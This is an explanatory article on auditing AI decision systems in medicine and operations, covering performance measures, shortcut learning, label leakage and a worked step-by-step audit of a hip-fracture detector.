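# Auditing how AI systems reach decisions in clinics and operations, and the jobs this creates

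## What does it mean to audit how an AI system reached a decision?

An AI audit is a documented examination of an AI system, or of the decisions people make with its help, against stated criteria. The auditor must be able to report a failure. The practice borrows from financial auditing and from the safety procedures of the aircraft and medical device industries. Audits are useful to hospitals, insurers, employers and banks because these organizations now act on the outputs of AI systems and often cannot see what those outputs are based on.

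Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, describes a hypothetical but ordinary case. An AI system flags a lung nodule (a small spot) on a CT scan and puts the probability of cancer at 87%. The radiologist receives that number and a heat map, an overlay marking the parts of the image that most influenced the result. When the patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, the radiologist realises that the system has given her a conclusion without reasons she can pass on.

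She still has to choose. *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence generated Brock score to determine malignancy risk* (2026) reports that CT scans in the United States find about 1.5 million lung nodules a year, most of them benign. For the uncertain ones, *Pulmonary nodules*, a 2026 review, lists the options as watching, an early repeat CT, a PET/CT (a scan that also shows how active the tissue is), biopsy, or surgical removal. Clinicians and guidelines often differ over which to choose. Waiting can let a cancer spread, while a needless biopsy can injure someone who was well.

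The 87% is loosely a recommendation, meaning an output that someone may follow or set aside. The decision is the choice that changes what happens to the patient, and here the radiologist makes it. Lee, Borah and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world before-and-after evaluation of AI support for lung cancer diagnosis*, studied three American clinics where the two are easy to tell apart. The clinics use Virtual Nodule Clinic, from the British company Optellum, which scores each nodule from 1 to 10. After seeing the score, a clinician discharges the patient, keeps watch or intervenes, and the software stores that choice. In other settings the output can itself be the decision, as when an insurer's system refuses a claim and no employee looks at it.

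### The systems and the organisations behind them

Four kinds of system recur in this field. A risk score combines a limited set of facts into a probability. The Mayo and Brock models do this for lung nodules, using clinical facts and scan features. An image classifier works from the picture itself and is usually a neural network, whose output depends on millions of interacting parameters that, as Ankolekar notes, even the developers cannot fully trace. A large language model (LLM) learns from text and answers in text, and a clinician can use it to work through a case. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, reported a survey in which 31.5% of hospitals already had generative AI, the family to which LLMs belong, built into their health records. An AI agent takes a series of actions, such as ordering tests or changing records, so an auditor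 has no single output to examine. A product can combine these kinds, as Virtual Nodule Clinic does with one component that reads radiology reports to find patients and another that scores their scans.

Optellum, which builds the system, is the developer here. The clinics that use it on patients are deployers, as are organisations that use such systems on customers or staff. An auditor needs the developer's knowledge of the training data and design, and the deployer's knowledge of its patients, its scanners and what its staff did with the output. Tokur, von Stackelberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison of three commercial AI tools for detection and malignancy assessment* that commercial nodule software was trained mainly on screening scans, yet hospitals can also use it on nodules found by accident, where the background risk is different. A developer's test on screening patients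 would not reveal that mismatch.

### Four things an auditor can examine

"Auditing the AI" can mean at least four different examinations, and a good result in one is weak evidence about the rest.

The obvious question in an audit is whether the system's outputs are right. *Beyond ideals* (Liefgreen, Weinstein and colleagues, 2023) reports a broad definition from the medical auditing literature, which counts any inaccurate output as an algorithmic error, including one that departs from the system's expected performance. To find such errors, an auditor needs cases where the truth is known by other means. Tokur and colleagues accepted as confirmation a tissue diagnosis or, for benign nodules, at least two years without suspicious change.

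Correct answers don't show what an AI system based them on. The basis of a decision is the inputs and learned patterns that made the system give this output rather than another. In the sample of Tokur and colleagues, about half of the malignant nodules came from scans with contrast dye, compared with a fifth of the benign ones. A model trained on a similar collection could learn to treat the dye as a sign of cancer, and it would still score well on new patients from the same hospital. Such a pattern is called a shortcut because it predicts the label in the training data but has no medical or causal bearing on it. The tools in the study came from elsewhere, and their ranking held on scans with and without dye.

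An explanation is an account of why a system gave an output, produced by either the system itself or a separate method. It is faithful if it matches what actually produced the output, rather than just sounding right. The radiologist's heat map is a limited explanation because it shows which region of the image most influenced the output, but not what the model detected there. How well any method identifies what produced an output is a separate question.

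An auditor can also review how the developer built the system and who approved it, without examining its outputs. Medical device makers already record this information. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes the design history file, in which a device maker keeps the evidence of each design step, review and risk assessment. The paper also stresses intended use. The same algorithm carries very different risks when it sorts pictures of cats and when it looks for tumours, so approval for one use does not cover the other.

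An audit can also examine how people use the system. Lee and colleagues compared matched periods before and after their three clinics adopted the software. The number of patients who had at least one invasive procedure rose from 61 to 100, and confirmed lung cancers rose from 37 to 48, though chance could explain the increase in cancers. No accuracy figure for the score would have predicted either number, because both depend on which patients the clinic finds and whom the clinicians choose to biopsy. The study had no control group and Optellum took part in the analysis, so it is poor evidence that the software caused the change, but an auditor examining how the software is used would want counts like these.

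Auditing an individual decision relies on the audit trail, the stored record of inputs, model version, output and human action from which someone can reconstruct the decision. The version matters because clinics can run different versions of the same product, as all three clinics described by Lee and colleagues did. A note in the chart that "the AI gave it an 8" would not let anyone rerun the case. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* (2026) proposes provenance logging, the automatic recording of where data and results came from, as the technical mechanism for continuous audit.

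### What an audit adds to a test

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between evaluation, verification and auditing, terms that people often use interchangeably. Evaluation measures or characterises a system, while verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Raji and colleagues start from an older definition by the engineering body IEEE, which describes an audit as an independent evaluation of whether software and the processes behind it conform to the applicable rules, standards and procedures. Under both definitions, an auditor needs a claim, rule or standard to check against, which the test itself does not supply.

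A test can stop at counting results, but an audit also needs a rule for judging them, preferably written down before anyone sees the counts. In the nodule study, Tokur and colleagues ran two tools on the same 374 patients, 189 with a malignant nodule and 185 with a benign one. At the cut-offs they chose, Aview LCS, a Korean product, flagged 179 of the cancers and raised 94 false alarms. Virtual Nodule Clinic flagged 143 of the cancers and raised 21 false alarms. If the rule is that a tool may miss no more than one cancer in ten, Aview passes and Virtual Nodule Clinic fails. If the rule is that at least four in five patients with benign nodules must be spared a false alarm, Virtual Nodule Clinic passes and Aview fails.

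An audit also needs evidence that a second person could check, and a record of what followed. *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, lists the usual steps: setting the scope, mapping where the system is vulnerable, collecting documents, testing, considering how to reduce the risks, and making a post-audit decision, which may include repeating the audit. It finds no harmonised guidance on which roles an audit team must contain and no formal requirement for how often audits should happen, so two hospitals can both truthfully say they audit their AI while doing quite different amounts of work.

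An audit also needs someone entitled to report a failure, and the two groups differ on who that should be. Raji and colleagues, most of them Google employees when they wrote, argue for auditors inside the company. Outsiders can often see only a model's outputs, and they tend to arrive after launch, when the harm may already have happened. An internal team sees the training data and can inform a decision to abandon the product. Brundage and colleagues are wary of companies "checking their own homework" and want independent outsiders with deep, secure access to confidential material. An auditor needs both access and the freedom to deliver bad news. A hospital that buys a system is an outsider to the developer, however thoroughly it audits its own wards. Brundage and colleagues write about the developers of the most capable general models, and they add that an audit of a company building on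 such a model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too.

The same paper also warns that audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks as developers adjust models and users change their habits. It therefore recommends that each finding state the conditions under which it would no longer hold.

### The measures, and a worked example

Audits of outputs rely on a few measures. Many systems produce a number and raise an alert when it exceeds a threshold that someone has chosen. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients who get an alert. Specificity is the share of patients without the illness who get none. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct.

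Take 1,000 patients, 50 of them ill, and a system with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not ill | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The system catches 40 of the 50 ill patients. It also raises an alert for a tenth of the 950 others, which is 95 people. The positive predictive value is 40 ÷ (40 + 95), or about 30%, so roughly seven alerts in ten are false. This problem isn't visible in the overall accuracy. The system is right about 895 patients in 1,000, but a system that never raised an alert would be right about 950 while missing everyone who is ill. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, warns that accuracy can mislead in this way when a condition is rare.

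The figure is low because the illness is rare. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) explains that sensitivity is calculated only from patients who have the illness and specificity only from those who don't, so changing only the ratio between the two groups affects neither measure. Positive predictive value is calculated from both groups, so it changes with the ratio. In the study by Tokur and colleagues, Virtual Nodule Clinic had a sensitivity of 75.7%, a specificity of 88.7% and a positive predictive value of 87.2%, in a sample where half the nodules were malignant. With the same sensitivity and specificity but only 50 ill patients in 1,000, there would be about 38 true alerts and 108 false ones, for a positive predictive value of 26%. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise the 87% to a clinic where the value would be closer to 26%.

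Even that calculation is too favorable to the tool, because in practice the kind of patient changes along with the ratio. When Tokur and colleagues kept only the nodules with a tissue diagnosis, the tool's AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.74. Presumably the benign nodules in that group had looked bad enough to biopsy, which made them harder to tell from cancer.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the illness gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients, not on the size of the probabilities it gives them. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster,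 Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant and reached an AUROC of 0.91 on 894 women. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but the model would then steer even a woman at extreme risk away from cancer surgery.

Measuring calibration would catch this. A system is well calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often the predicted outcomes occur. Among many patients given the radiologist's figure of 87%, about 87 in 100 should have cancer. If only 60 do, the figure overstates the risk, even if the system ranks every patient correctly. No one can check calibration on a single patient, and even a good result may be uninformative. Tokur and colleagues had to convert the 1-to-10 scores into probabilities first, and they caution that their near-perfect calibration slopes came from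 the same data they had used for the conversion.

Van Calster and colleagues argue that good discrimination (ranking) and good calibration cannot by themselves justify putting a model into practice, because neither accounts for the harm each kind of mistake does. The choice of threshold weighs those harms against each other. A 10% threshold for advanced surgery on an ovarian tumour means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each one that a patient needed. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, so before judging whether the alerts are right, an auditor has to find out who set the threshold and on what medical grounds.

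### Clinical and operational settings

Clinical AI systems influence diagnosis, triage (who gets attention first) and treatment. In the American Medical Association (AMA) *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, only 17% of responding doctors said they used AI to assist diagnosis in early 2026, up from 12% in 2024.

Operational settings include insurance claims, staffing, bed allocation, hiring and credit. The figure in the AMA survey closest to operational use is the 28% of doctors who used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21%. This is more paperwork than decision-making, although a billing code affects what an insurer pays. *Towards algorithm auditing* (2024) applies one idea of auditing to medicine, employment and finance, covering an algorithm's safety, legality and ethics.

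Clinical and operational audits use the same terms, but the outcomes needed to check a decision can be missing in operations. A biopsy or two years of scans will usually show whether a lung nodule was cancerous. When a system screens out a job applicant, nobody learns how well she would have done the work, and when a bank refuses a loan, there is no repayment record to check. An auditor of those systems cannot fill in every cell of the table above, and must rely more on the basis of the decision, the audit trail and how comparable people were treated.

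## Why do organisations need to know what an AI decision rested on?

An AI system can pass every test its developer runs and still make predictions that are unsafe to act on. The pattern it relies on may hold only at the hospitals that supplied the training data, or only as long as nobody changes a patient's treatment because of the prediction. The best-documented examples come from medicine, where researchers could check afterwards what had happened to the patients.

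### The pneumonia model and the asthma patients

In the mid-1990s, a group of American researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), written by Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, and his colleagues, describes what happened. The most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUROC of 0.86, well above the 0.77 of logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, but the team decided that the neural network was too risky to use on patients.

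Their reason came from a second model, which produced readable rules from the same data. One rule gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of dying. This is medically backwards, but it matched the records. Hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the care that had lowered their risk.

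The neural network had presumably picked up the same pattern, though nobody could read it there. The researchers could have patched the asthma problem once they knew of it, but they worried more about similar patterns that the rules had not revealed. For the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues went back to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients with a type of model that graphs each factor's effect on the risk. The model ranked patients about as well as the less readable methods they compared it with. The graphs clearly showed the asthma effect and similar effects for other conditions.

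### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) draws on 158,323 X-rays from three American institutions. About 34% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with roughly 1% at the National Institutes of Health and Indiana University. Because of this difference, a model that can identify where an image came from can predict the diagnosis fairly well from that alone.

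The researchers trained a neural network to name the hospital an image came from instead of the disease, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. They then trained a pneumonia model on the Mount Sinai and NIH images together. Its AUROC was 0.93 on new images from those two places and 0.82 on images from Indiana. Ranking the pooled images only by hospital would have given an AUROC of 0.86. Heat maps pointed to part of the explanation, since some of the influential regions lay at the edges of the image, where technicians place metal markers to show left and right.

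This problem grew worse during COVID-19, because developers in 2020 were in a hurry and often took their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another. Any difference between the collections then predicted the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt models of this kind. Their AUROC fell from above 0.99 on images from the original sources to around 0.7 on images from elsewhere. To find out why, they used a second network to redraw X-rays until the model's prediction changed, then examined what was different. Some of the changes were in the lungs, but others were in text markers and the patient's position.

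A model can lose accuracy at a new hospital without having relied on a shortcut. *Toward universal representations of the living* (Vallée, 2026) notes that the mix of patients may differ, as may the local rules for labelling images, and that these causes can occur together with shortcuts. It cites a review in which most radiology models lost accuracy on outside data, commonly between 0.05 and 0.15 of AUROC. Zech and DeGrave used additional experiments to link the drops in their own studies to the wrong features.

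### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

Some American hospitals offer care-management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra nursing help and easier access to appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a widely used algorithm for choosing these patients. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme.

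The researchers studied 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients and compared how ill those with the same score were. At the automatic cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. The researchers had access to the algorithm's inputs and training target as well as its scores, which outsiders rarely get, and the target explained the gap. The developer had trained the algorithm to predict what a patient would cost, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. The American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, about $1,800 a year less in this sample. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. If the hospital had selected patients by illness, the Black share of those automatically identified would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

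Strictly speaking this was not a shortcut, because the algorithm had found real causes of cost. The fault lay in the choice of label.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes health-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own patients in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). According to a summary from NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, 2,552 of the 38,455 hospital stays involved sepsis, and the model missed 1,709 of these, or 67%. It raised alerts on 18% of all stays, so only about one alert in eight was correct.

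Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but the Michigan team measured 0.63. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan IHPI, points to how Epic had defined sepsis. For training, Epic set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. The model also used antibiotics as an input, which *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists among the likely reasons for its poor results. The model could therefore get credit for flagging patients whose doctors were already treating them.

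This is called label leakage. Information that exists only because the outcome has happened, or because someone has already recognised it, reaches the model and inflates its score. Epic disputed the Michigan findings, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Results at other hospitals ranged from 0.47, which is worse than a coin toss, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

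Epic released a second version in 2022. The new version replaced the old formula with a large set of decision trees, let each hospital retrain the model on its own past patients, and adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition based on signs of infection and failing organs. In *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, the company explained that Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed the first model.

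Wong and colleagues ran both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across sites, and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the old version's. This is an improvement, though most alerts are still false. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the original.

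It is less certain whether the leak has closed. When Wong and colleagues counted only the scores from before a doctor's first order for antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis), the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the new version at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, in which the scores were stored but not shown to clinicians. Removing scores from after an order for antibiotics or blood cultures made no difference under Sepsis-3. Removing those from after the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. A separate measure of precision rose at the same time, which suggests that removing these scores also changed which patients were compared,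 so leakage may not account for the whole fall.

Even the Sepsis-3 label depends partly on what doctors do, because an infection counts as suspected only if someone ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody treated therefore does not count as a missed case.

### The same faults in newer systems

In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked at a form of leakage that anyone who knows hospital billing could spot. Hospitals finalise a patient's diagnosis codes after discharge, so a model that uses those codes to predict whether the patient will die during the same stay is using information recorded after the outcome.

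To see how much this could matter, they trained three standard models on diagnosis codes alone, leaving out vital signs, laboratory results and medication. The data covered 422,534 admissions at a Boston hospital, 2% of which ended in death. All three models reached an AUROC of about 0.97, higher than published models that had used far more of the record. The influential codes included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. One of the models also relied on the code for a superficial injury to the cornea. They suggest that clinicians record such a minor complaint only when a patient is fairly stable.

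Ramadan and colleagues then reviewed 100 prediction studies based on the same public database or its predecessor. Of the 92 that predicted something during the current stay, 37 used these codes as inputs, although the documentation of both databases warns against it. The review does not show how much each study's result depended on the codes. Some codes describe things a doctor would have known on the first day, such as diabetes carried over from an earlier visit. The review also does not measure how common the problem is in private hospital data, where outsiders are less likely to notice it.

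Errors in large language models can be harder to see, because the models take ordinary writing as input and almost any feature of it might affect the answer. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in nine ways that left the clinical facts unchanged, such as adding typing errors, extra spaces, slang or anxious phrasing. They then asked four models whether the patient should come in or manage at home. The alterations made the models recommend managing at home about 7% to 9% more often. One of the four was GPT-4, which developers have since replaced several times, so the size of the effect in current models is an open question.

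In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in details such as the patient's race, income, housing or sexual orientation. Models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as having a high income. For some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients, they recommended a mental health assessment roughly six to seven times as often as the doctors' baseline called for. Because the versions were otherwise identical, the differences in advice must have come from these details or from randomness in the models' answers, which averages out over a large number of runs.

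### Would outcome testing have been enough?

A hospital manager might reasonably reply that none of this requires knowing what a decision rested on. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials show that they work. On this view, a hospital can test a system on its own patients and switch it off if the results are bad.

This reply is right for the first Epic model. The Michigan team established the model's poor performance by counting outcomes, without access to its code. The other cases are more mixed.

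| Fault | Would outcome testing at a new site have caught it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma lowers pneumonia risk | No | If the new hospital also gives asthma patients intensive care, few of them die and the prediction looks correct |
| Pneumonia model recognises the hospital | Yes, at Indiana | Accuracy fell where the hospital cues no longer helped |
| COVID-19 model uses markers and positioning | Often | A site whose images share the same cues would hide it |
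| Cost stands in for need | Not if the test outcome is cost | The cost predictions were accurate; comparing scores with illness exposes the gap |
| First Epic Sepsis Model | Yes | It missed two-thirds of cases, though a test that defined onset by treatment would have flattered it |
| Diagnosis codes leak the outcome | Not on past records | Final codes contain the same hindsight at every hospital; a live test would fail because the codes do not exist yet |
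| LLM advice shifts with wording | Unlikely | Each patient sends one message, so nobody sees the answer to the other wording |
| LLM advice shifts with social attributes | In part | Comparing groups may show a gap, but real groups also differ medically |

In their work on COVID-19, DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing a model on outside data is not enough to show that it relies on disease, because the same shortcuts may also work at the next hospital.

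Better tests would catch most of the faults that the tests in this table missed. They would measure illness instead of cost, run on live data and submit the same case twice with different wording. But someone has to know which tests to run. In two studies, researchers knew what to measure because they knew something about what the system's output was based on. Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the gap because they knew that the algorithm predicted cost. The Michigan team chose its definition of sepsis knowing that the developer's definition depended on what clinicians did.

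The asthma case is harder for the manager because a hospital that has always admitted asthma patients has no record of what would happen if it sent them home. It could run a trial, but that would expose patients to a risk that a doctor could have recognised by reading the rule.

Organisations also need to test outcomes, even when they know what a decision rested on. The second Epic model reached 60% sensitivity at a score of 14 in Michigan's test, but at Emory Healthcare in Georgia it took a score of 37. Inspecting the inputs would not have revealed either score.

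### What an organisation can do with the answer

Knowing what a system relies on lets an organisation predict where it will fail. Vallée describes a hypothetical early-warning system that does well at one hospital because it uses how often staff order blood tests and check on patients. These habits reflect how worried the staff are, and they differ between hospitals. A hospital that knew this would retest the system after changing its monitoring rules, which the AUROC alone would give it no reason to do.

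Knowing what a decision rested on also helps people fix the model. With the readable pneumonia model, a doctor could remove or redraw the asthma effect and leave the rest alone. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the developer of the care-management algorithm on a new label that combined cost with health, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. More data of the same kind would not have done that, because the algorithm already predicted its original target well.

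Patients may also ask for the reason behind a decision. If the care-management programme passes over a woman with five chronic conditions, she might be told that she is "low risk". The accurate answer is that the algorithm predicts she will cost less than other people, which she could contest by pointing to her illnesses. Bank customers and job applicants are in a similar position. An organisation that doesn't know the grounds for a decision can only repeat the score, like the radiologist with her 87%.

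The last reason concerns responsibility. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review of AI in hospitals, distinguishes between legal liability, the treating clinician's duty to review an output, the hospital's duty to govern its systems and the vendor's duties. It finds all four poorly specified. In one of the studies it covers, nobody had settled who was accountable for 12 missed diagnoses of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, calls this kind of gap an "accountability vacuum", but adds that some law does exist.

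Knowing what a decision rested on shows whose choice caused an error, though it does not settle who is liable. In the care-management case, the developer chose cost as the label, and the hospital used the score to select patients. Epic chose the first sepsis definition, and any hospital that adopted the model without testing it locally made a separate mistake. Without those facts, each party can blame another. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* raises the possibility that the doctor will also feel less responsible. A doctor who does may check the output less carefully.

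The public seems inclined to hold hospitals responsible for medical injuries involving AI. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments for *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, a paper in *npj Digital Public Health*. The first compared reactions to a medical injury that involved AI, a human doctor or both. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust*, people held the hospital more responsible, and were more inclined to take legal action, when AI was involved than when only a doctor was.

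The second experiment compared three ways for a doctor and an AI to work together. The AI did the main task with light supervision, produced an output that the doctor reviewed, or provided input that the doctor used in her own assessment. Participants blamed the hospital significantly less in the third case and said they would be less likely to complain.

The participants were answering a researcher's questions, and people who say they would sue often don't. The experiments also varied how involved the doctor was but didn't test whether she knew what the AI's output was based on, so they are only indirect evidence that knowing this matters. They do suggest that a hospital benefits when a doctor weighs the output against her own judgement. That is difficult if she cannot tell whether the output reflects the patient's lungs or the marker in the corner of the X-ray.

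## How is a diagnostic or risk-prediction model audited, step by step?

Two published procedures cover most of what an auditor of a predictive model does. Raji and colleagues designed theirs for internal audits, with five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapts these stages to medicine and splits the tasks between developers, who can change a system, and users such as hospitals, who can only change how and where their staff use it.

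The paper's example is a system that detects hip fractures on X-rays. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, one of the paper's authors, had audited it with another team. Suppose a hospital wants to use such a system in its emergency department so that doctors look at likely fractures sooner.

### Scope, workflow and possible failures

The auditor starts with the intended use. As Liu and colleagues note, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, expects a developer to name the condition a device detects and the patients it is for. The hospital has to compare that statement with its own plan. A developer may have tested the fracture detector for sorting the queue, with a radiologist still reading every image. If the hospital plans to send patients home when no alert appears, the developer's evidence doesn't cover that use.

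This is also the time to write down the pass marks. Our hospital requires the system to detect at least 80% of fractures, both overall and in any group of patients the hospital has reason to worry about. Raji and colleagues advise auditors to have little contact with the system at this stage, which also makes it harder for them to choose a pass mark they already know it meets.

Next the auditor maps the workflow, following an X-ray from the machine to the doctor's decision. The auditor records who takes the image and on which machine, where the alert appears, and what staff do when the software is down. Raji and colleagues recommend interviewing the people involved, because decisions that each make sense locally can cause trouble in combination. They have software engineers in mind, but decisions on a hospital ward can combine in the same way.

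The auditor also collects documents, including the model card (a short summary of a model's purpose, performance and limits) and the datasheet, which describes the training data. These can help the auditor decide where to look for problems. Raji and colleagues give the example of a smile detector for photo booths, trained on a collection of faces in which about 78% are of people aged 45 or under. An auditor who reads this will want to test the detector on older faces. In our example, the datasheet shows that nearly all the training X-rays came from fixed machines, while the hospital uses a portable machine for patients who can't leave their beds.

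With this information, the auditor lists what could go wrong. The method is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers have long used on aircraft and medical devices. In a common version, the auditor scores each failure for severity and likelihood and multiplies the two scores. The scores below are invented.

| Possible failure | Severity (1–5) | Likelihood (1–5) | Score | How to test it |
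|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses fractures on portable X-rays | 4 | 4 | 16 | Compare sensitivity by machine |
| Responds to a marker on the image and not to the bone | 4 | 3 | 12 | Cover the markers and rerun |
| Alert arrives after the patient has gone home | 5 | 2 | 10 | Time the alerts in a silent trial |
| False alarms delay other patients | 2 | 4 | 8 | Count false alarms per shift |

A second team would probably assign different scores. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that FMEA has problems with reproducibility and completeness. They value it for making people think through the risks and don't use the result to judge whether a system is acceptable. The scores mainly help an auditor with limited time decide what to test first.

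### Local validation

Many systems reach hospitals with little evidence that they help patients. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes a study of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. The researchers could link only 34 to registered prospective trials, and only three were evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, an earlier analysis found that most FDA-authorised AI devices relied on past data from a single site.

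Local validation fills part of this gap. The hospital selects a consecutive series of its own past patients, including difficult cases, and uses later scans, surgery or follow-up to establish who had a fracture. Whoever makes that judgment should not see the system's output. The auditor then runs the system on these cases, with the same version and threshold the hospital will use.

The audit should also check performance at the model's preset threshold. Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022), which reproduces a journal editorial, reports that sensitivity fell at that threshold in Oakden-Rayner's hip-fracture audit. The AUROC may not reveal such a drop because it covers every threshold. The AUROC may also fall at a new site. Vallée cites average reductions of roughly 0.04 to 0.10 for intensive care models.

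Testing on past records can't show whether the system will work on a live ward. *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice*, a 2026 editorial, notes that such testing doesn't establish whether the inputs will be available when the model needs them. This was the problem with diagnosis codes that hospitals finalise only after discharge. A silent trial tests this by running the system on live patients without showing staff its output. According to TechTarget's *6 clinician training strategies for AI clinical decision support*, NYU Langone Health in New York runs new tools in the background for months at a time, then shows live alerts to a small group of physicians, who judge whether they are accurate, timely and relevant.

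### Reading the errors

In our example, the hospital has 200 patients with confirmed fractures, and the system detects 170 of them. That is a sensitivity of 85%, which passes overall.

A radiologist now reviews the 30 missed fractures and a sample of the false alarms. A single miss may be bad luck, so the radiologist looks for a failure mode, which Liu and colleagues define as a tendency to malfunction under certain conditions. Oakden-Rayner's audit found several failure modes.

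Liu and colleagues argue that an auditor should count a correct output as an error if it clearly came from a flawed process, because the same process is likely to fail later. One shortcut they mention is a skin cancer model responding to the ink surgeons draw around a suspicious mole. A correct diagnosis based on that ink would count as an error.

The errors also matter because they may differ from a doctor's. Liu and colleagues attribute 60% to 70% of human errors in medical imaging to perception, such as failing to search the whole picture or relaxing after finding one abnormality. Software doesn't make those mistakes. If a system and a radiologist each detect 85% of fractures but miss different ones, using both would catch more than either alone. If they miss the same ones, the system adds little. The auditor can find out by checking the radiologists' original readings of the 30 missed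 cases.

### Comparing groups of patients

Of the 30 missed fractures, 14 were on portable X-rays, although the portable machine took only a fifth of the images with fractures.

| Machine | Fractures | Detected | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 160 | 144 | 90% | 84% to 94% |
| Portable | 40 | 26 | 65% | 50% to 78% |
| All | 200 | 170 | 85% | 79% to 89% |

The interval shows how uncertain each figure is. If the hospital repeated the test many times on new patients, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true sensitivity. The interval for portable X-rays is wide because it comes from only 40 patients. The problem is hard to see in the overall figure because most patients are in the larger group: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 65% = 85%.

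The auditor may conclude that the system detects a smaller share of fractures on portable X-rays at this hospital. If the true sensitivities were equal, a gap this large would arise by chance about three times in 10,000. The size of the gap is much less certain and could be about 11 to 41 percentage points. The auditor can also say that the system fails the 80% pass mark on portable X-rays, because even the top of the interval for its sensitivity on them is below 80%. If the hospital had set the mark at 75%, the result would have been inconclusive.

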